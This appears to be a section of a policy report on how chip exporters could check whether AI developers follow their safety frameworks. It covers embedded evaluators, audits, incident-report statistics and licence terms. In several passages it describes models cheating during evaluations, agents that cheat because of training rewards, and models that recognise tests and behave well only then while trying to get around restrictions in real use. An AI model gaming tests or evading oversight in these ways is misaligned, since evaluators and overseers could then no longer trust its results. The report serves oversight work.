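Measured effects of the scheme on accidents are hard to find, although the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* calls it a "proven" instrument. Costa Rica's return to Category 1 shows that its regulator satisfied the FAA's inspectors again, but not that flying became safer or that the country would have left the problems unfixed without the scheme. Accidents are so rare that a single country's record reveals little, which is also why King and Lenox used routine emissions to judge chemical companies. The programme is useful evidence that an access condition can last for decades and that inspectors can apply it to practice as well as to law, but poor evidence of how much such a condition improves safety.

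### Which features carry over to AI

Several of Gujarat's reforms could also apply to AI, because they do not depend on what the auditor measures. An independent body could choose a developer's outside testers and pay them from a common fund, so that the developer could not pick lenient testers or withhold payment for a bad report. None of the twelve published frameworks promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, so the conflict of interest in AI is at least as serious as it was in Gujarat. Testers would be harder to find than auditors were in Gujarat, where the trial could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year and on colleges qualified to check them. Probably only a handful of organisations can test whether a frontier model would help with weapons.

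Rechecking is more difficult because it needs a reliable measurement. Engineers who sample the same wastewater pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on the testers' effort, skill and tools. If one team gets a model to complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks and a second team with better tools gets it to complete 45%, the first team may have been dishonest or only less skilled. Even if both teams get 20%, both may have missed something that a determined attacker would find. It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one.

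Gujarat's bonus scheme, which rewarded auditors whose readings agreed with the rechecks, would therefore need changing. If the second team of AI testers were weaker, this rule would penalise the first team for finding more. Rewarding whichever team drew more ability out of the model would make more sense. This would not encourage many false alarms, because testers who claim that a model can carry out a cyberattack can usually demonstrate it on a test system, though help with biological weapons is harder to demonstrate safely.

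In one respect, AI models are easier to recheck than factories. Pollution changes from day to day, and a plant that expects an auditor can run its filters for the visit. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, and two teams can test that copy months apart.

The pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors would rarely be visible in AI. Their pollution readings were suspicious because hundreds of them fell just below the limit, while rechecks showed that the true figures were spread much more widely. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% against a limit of 50%, but that was a single result. About a dozen companies publish frameworks, and each releases a few major models a year, so an outsider would struggle to tell manipulation from coincidence by looking at scores alone.

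King and Lenox could also compare members of Responsible Care with non-members in the same database, because American law made large factories report their emissions whether or not they had joined. They warn that in many other industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". Nobody studying AI has comparable data, because developers choose many of their own tests and publish different results for different models. A government could require all large developers, including those without frameworks, to report a few common measurements. Researchers could then at least examine whether companies with frameworks behave differently, although a dozen companies would provide far weaker evidence than King and Lenox's 3,606 facilities.

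The FATF's experience is more encouraging. Money laundering is also hard to measure, since criminals do not report it, yet assessors still manage to separate countries with good laws from countries where the laws work. They collect many kinds of evidence, such as investigations and prosecutions, and leave the burden of proof with the government being assessed. Assessors of AI developers could do the same with records of delayed releases, added safeguards and overruled staff. The resulting score would be a judgement, though, and unlike in Gujarat, there would be no independent reading to check it against.

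Some parts of a framework can be measured directly, much like pollution from a plant's pipe. Hired attackers can try to steal a model's weights, and testers can send a released model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Companies would probably improve fastest on these parts if outsiders measured them and officials punished bad results, just as Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up most because they faced the worst penalties. Companies might also move staff and money away from the capability tests, where outsiders would find a decline harder to notice.

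## How an exporter could tell practice from paper

A developer could neglect its capability tests without changing its published framework, so an exporter would need other evidence, preferably from records the developer keeps for its own use, like the payroll data that exposed ZTE. American prosecutors already look for such evidence when they judge a company's internal rules, and their questions are a good place to start.

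### What prosecutors ask

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors assess the compliance programme of a company under investigation, meaning its system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking by its own staff. Their assessment affects whether they bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and whether the company must accept a monitor. The three main questions are whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The Department also tells prosecutors to probe whether a company has only a "paper program".

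Many of the detailed questions prosecutors ask are about events, such as whether concerns from compliance staff have ever led the company to stop or change a deal, and whether managers have refused those staff resources and on what grounds. They also ask whether compliance staff meet the directors, whether senior managers attend those meetings, and whether anyone has used the confidential reporting line. A company can write a policy quickly, but it can't answer these questions well unless someone has successfully raised an objection.

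The questions apply to AI with little change. An exporter would ask about delayed launches instead of stopped deals, and about the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations instead of compliance staff. The Department asks whether a company spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting risks. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is the share of its chips that safety testers get to use, and a chip exporter is well placed to ask about that.

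The Department calls its list "neither a checklist nor a formula", and it gives no data on whether companies with good answers break the law less often. Prosecutors also get involved after something has gone wrong, and they can legally compel documents. An exporter would usually be judging a company that has not been caught doing anything wrong, although it can withhold the licence until the company answers. The Department allows prosecutors to give credit to a good programme that failed to prevent an offence, and an exporter should be similarly careful not to treat one incident as proof that a framework is for show.

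### Six tests, from cheap to expensive

An official could do the first few of these tests mostly by reading. Rerunning an evaluation takes specialists, secure computers and weeks of work. The order is approximate because the work each test requires depends on how much the developer cooperates.

| Test | What the exporter examines | Access needed | How a company could fake it | A good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
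| Staff, budgets and vetoes | Appointments, spending, chips set aside for testing, overruled decisions | Internal records | Give the title to someone without power, or count product staff as safety staff | The named official has stopped something and kept the job |
| Changed launches | Schedules, test results and decisions, all dated | Internal records and business partners' copies | Set a false early date, or blame safety for a commercial delay | A costly change that followed a test result |
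| Models against evaluations | Lists of all large training runs and all evaluations | Training logs and the data centre's bills | Leave out internal models, or call a new model an update | Every large run has an evaluation dated before the model's first use |
| Incident reports against known incidents | The company's reports and other people's accounts | The reports, victims, security researchers | Report only what outsiders already know | Reports of incidents nobody else had noticed |
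| Confidential interviews | Staff accounts of how decisions happen | A full staff list and private meetings | Choose or coach the staff | Engineers outside the safety team describe the same process as the documents |
| Rerun evaluations | The same model, tested by outsiders | A stored copy of the model, the test set-up, secure computers | Hand over a weaker copy, or restrict time and tools | Outsiders find no more than the company did |

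A safety official's unused veto is hard to interpret, because the company may have had nothing to stop or the official may have thought it unwise to try. An exporter can learn more by asking for records of the arguments the official lost, including the reasons executives gave at the time, since a company that invents its records is unlikely to invent embarrassing ones. The Justice Department also asks about pay, rank and staff turnover, and whether employees can meet their commercial targets while following the rules. If the launch team's bonuses depend on a May release, a safety official who asks for a delay until June is asking colleagues to give up money.

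Companies other than the developer hold the best records of a changed launch. If a developer emailed a cloud company in March to say a new model was coming in May, the cloud company has a copy the developer cannot alter. The exporter would also need the test result and the record of the decision, to see which came first and whether the framework had anything to do with the change. Without them, it could not be sure why the launch changed, just as outsiders cannot be sure why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

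The list of trained models has to include those the company never released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in deeper access, but the intrusion did involve experimental models.

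The data-centre operator's bills can help an exporter check a developer's list of training runs. Suppose the bills for the Canadian developer that rents 12,000 H100s in Malaysia show 200 days of nearly full use, and the developer lists two training runs that took 130 days between them. The developer might have used the other 70 days for failed experiments, serving customers or training a model missing from the list. At their theoretical peak, the chips would need about 98 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so 70 days would be too short for a whole training run of that size but long enough for most of one. The exporter could at least ask the developer to account for those 70 days.

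Interviews work best when the exporter picks the people, ideally at random and including some who have left. It could ask each of them separately who can stop a launch, when that last happened and which tests came before the latest model. Staff who have never heard of the framework are a bad sign, however good the documents are. Interviews also depend on people feeling safe to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but staff who believe them will say less to an official.

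Rerunning an evaluation gives the most direct evidence and needs the most access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating, so even capable testers with good access may not produce a single number.

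The exporter could require a company to file a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights when training ends, to keep it from giving testers a weaker copy. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. The testers could then confirm that the model they received matched the fingerprint, though the company could still file the fingerprint of the wrong model.

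### How much each piece of evidence is worth

Evidence is useful to the exporter when real firms, which follow their frameworks, produce it much more often than sham firms, which comply only on paper. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a developer's practice is real. For each piece of evidence, the official updates the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (share of real firms with the evidence ÷ share of sham firms with it)

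Suppose, using invented figures, that an exporter thinks a firm is 50% likely to have real safety practices. If 99% of real firms and 95% of sham firms publish a framework, real firms are only 1.04 times as likely to have one, and seeing it raises the exporter's estimate to 51%. If 40% of real firms and 5% of sham firms can document a launch that they changed because of a test, real firms are eight times as likely to have that record, and seeing it raises the estimate from 50% to 89%.

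| Evidence | Real firms | Sham firms | Chance that practice is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Documented change to a launch | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| The same, after sham firms learn to stage one | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| No documented change | 60% | 95% | 39% |

A missing record in the last row is only weak evidence against a company, because most real firms in this example have no such record either. A young developer whose models have never come near a capability threshold would have had no reason to delay anything. The official should find out whether a company's framework has ever applied before counting a missing record against it.

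An exporter can multiply the ratios from several tests only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each group, and they probably aren't. Suppose that 60% of real firms and 15% of sham firms can show that their safety official used a veto. This ratio is 4, and multiplying it by 8 gives odds of 32 to 1, or a 97% chance that the firm is real. But the veto and the delayed launch may be the same event, and a sham firm that staged the delay would probably have written the veto memo in the same week.

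Suppose instead that, among firms with a record of a changed launch, 90% of the real ones and 80% of the sham ones also have a record of a veto. The veto record then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, to 9 to 1, which makes the chance that a firm is real 90%. That is an increase of one percentage point, compared with the eight points expected from multiplying the two tests' separate ratios.

An exporter learns more from a set of tests if no single department could fake them all. The compliance office can produce a memo and an organisation chart, but it does not control the data centre's bills, what a randomly chosen engineer says or what outside testers find. Even these tests can all fail at once, for example if the developer keeps a whole project secret from most of its staff.

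### Why zero incident reports can be a bad sign

A developer might report no incidents because its models behaved well, because nobody looked for incidents, or because somebody decided not to report them. Which explanation is most likely depends on how many incidents a similar company would normally have.

Suppose a large developer that runs thousands of agents averages four reportable incidents a year. Suppose also that it finds and reports half of them if it follows its framework, but reports only 5% if it complies only on paper. Assuming that incidents happen independently, it would report none in about 14% of years if it follows the framework and in about 82% if it doesn't. An official who considered the two cases equally likely, and then saw a year without reports, should put the chance that the developer follows its framework at about 14%.

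For a small developer that averages one incident every five years, the same calculation gives 48%, so an exporter can learn almost nothing from a year with no reported incidents. Nobody has good figures for how often such incidents happen. But OpenAI reportedly acknowledged dozens to investigators, so an exporter would have reason to question a developer of similar size that reported none.

An exporter can better estimate what share of its incidents a developer reports by comparing the reports with incidents known from other sources. If victims and researchers independently found ten incidents, and the developer had already reported six of them, it probably reports about 60% of its incidents. The estimate would be too high if the developer reports mainly what it expects outsiders to find. The exporter should check the dates and give more credit for reports that arrived before anyone else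 knew about the incident.

Justice Department prosecutors ask whether a company tests its reporting line by following a report from start to finish. An exporter could run a similar check by arranging with a few senior executives to stage an incident, such as an agent crossing a marked boundary in a closed environment, and seeing whether a report arrives by the deadline.

None of this works if the exporter punishes companies for the number of reports they send, because the careful developer in the example would send two a year and the careless one almost none. Penalties should instead apply to late, false or missing reports.

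### Outside auditing in late 2026

An exporter probably could not run the more expensive tests with its own staff, so it would depend on outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the products a company sells and also how it uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions.

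One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranked by how much confidence an audit can give. They range from time-limited checks to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI. According to The Decoder, that level roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, while the fourth would give "treaty-grade" assurance. An exporter that required the first level would meet little resistance but would probably change little. The fourth is closer to what a government would want before trusting a developer in a rival state.

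California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry where AI auditors would enrol with the state and people could report auditors' misconduct. The registry would help an exporter find auditors and see complaints about them, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

The biggest change came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are independent but work inside the company with access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

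Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. These announcements are evidence that METR has access, but its findings will be better evidence of whether that access is enough.

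Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. An exporter that accepted "an independent evaluation" from Anthropic could therefore receive very different kinds of review.

OpenAI moved more slowly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal:

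| Arrangement | Size and timing | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Narrow redactions only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI may redact confidential information, and staff conversations need its attestation or independent confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions, and nothing may appear about internal-only models |

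Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal.

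The other two arrangements are harder to classify. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR intends to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but on a smaller scale than METR had proposed.

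Critics say that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the assessors credible and is glad that the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but he finds that it falls short of the promise.

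A framework condition would rarely apply to either company, but an exporter could still borrow contract terms from the pilots. A licence could copy Transluce's right to report refusals and the freedom to publish that METR had at Anthropic, and require that the unredacted report also go to the exporter.

### What gets in the way

Companies worry that evaluators will pass their trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after the companies had endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic gave METR on 15 October were looser.

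Developers reasonably worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, but a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. For example, a description of how a company rewards its agents in training might explain both why they are good at their work and why they cheat. One measure under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators, but then interviews would no longer be confidential. Another is to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, which would tie up some of the few people who can do this work. A government that already reads confidential licence applications could receive the sensitive parts itself, though a developer in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen might not trust the US government to keep them from American competitors.

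There are few evaluators. Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. An exercise of that size every year at each of the twelve companies with frameworks would occupy 24 specialists full time. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, was raising money in January 2026 for a total staff of 14, and METR is already on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had only six days on site and so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

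Who pays the evaluator also matters. Anthropic has named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but in the Gujarat trial, auditors reported much more truthfully when the plants neither chose nor paid them.

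Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure on Transluce, but another remains because it hopes for broader access in 2027 and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Gujarat's remedy of assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund would reduce both pressures, and a charge on licences could pay for it. A 0.5% charge on a $400 million chip order would raise $2 million. At an assumed $300,000 per specialist per year, staff for an exercise of Apollo's size would cost $600,000, leaving $1.4 million, a reasonable sum for computing.

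The last obstacle is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, an ability evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo lists it among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass both an honest evaluation by the developer and an honest rerun by outsiders. Comparing test results with logs of real use would help. If a model tried to get around its restrictions in none of 2,000 staged tasks but in 12 of 2,000 similar tasks during ordinary work, the testers should suspect that it could recognise the tests.

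This problem makes it harder to judge a model's safety, but it has less effect on judging whether a company follows its framework. A developer that tests carefully, checks its results against its logs and delays a launch because they don't match is following its framework, even if it still misses something. An exporter should judge how carefully the developer tests and how it responds to what it finds, and should not treat a passed test as a guarantee that the model is safe.

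### Licences that give the tests consequences

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Under a framework condition, the licence has to ensure that the findings have that influence.

The simplest way is to release chips in instalments. Suppose a developer's allocation is worth $500 million to it and arrives in four equal yearly deliveries. Complying only on paper saves it $38 million over four years, or $9.5 million a year, as in the earlier example. After each delivery, the exporter runs its tests and cancels the remaining chips if it finds paper compliance.

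| Year | Value of chips still to come | Detection chance needed for ordinary savings | Detection chance needed if the framework also calls for a $300M delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375M | 2.5% | 83% |
| 2 | $250M | 3.8% | Impossible (124%) |
| 3 | $125M | 7.6% | Impossible (248%) |
| 4 | $0 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The exporter need not run every test every year. If rerunning the evaluations catches 60% of developers who comply only on paper, and the exporter does this in one randomly chosen year out of four, such a developer faces a 15% chance of detection each year. That is enough to deter ordinary corner-cutting in the first three years. Because the year is chosen at random, the developer also can't prepare only for the year of the tests.

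The main weakness of delivering chips in instalments is that the exporter has nothing left to withhold under that licence after the final delivery. A deposit returned after a last audit would help, as would the prospect of another licence. Instalments can also hurt an honest developer that needs all its chips at once for a large training run, so the exporter should commit to finishing its checks by a fixed date.

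Graded penalties deal with the exporter's reluctance to act. A late incident report might bring more frequent audits, a missed evaluation might postpone the next instalment, and a false statement might forfeit the deposit. The exporter would then reserve cancellation for the worst cases, such as releasing a model that the developer's own official had vetoed.

The weakness is that a developer may choose to pay a small penalty rather than comply. If the penalty for skipping an evaluation is $5 million and skipping it saves $20 million, a developer under pressure will skip it. The penalty therefore has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping, and it has to rise with each repetition. The exporter must also avoid putting serious breaches in the mildest category, which it will be tempted to do for the same reasons it hesitated to cancel.

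The licence could also require advance notice of changes to a framework. A developer might have to send the exporter the old and new wording 60 days before a change takes effect, explain the change, and wait for consent if it affects a listed commitment. Changes that only strengthen safeguards could apply at once. If such a rule had covered Google DeepMind, officials could have accepted the addition of new risks in version 3.0 of its framework while questioning the vaguer thresholds.

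This kind of notice covers only the framework's text. A developer can keep the wording and change how it interprets it, as OpenAI's critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The exporter would also have to ask for notice of new interpretations, but a developer may not consider its interpretation new, or may not settle on one until the week of a launch.
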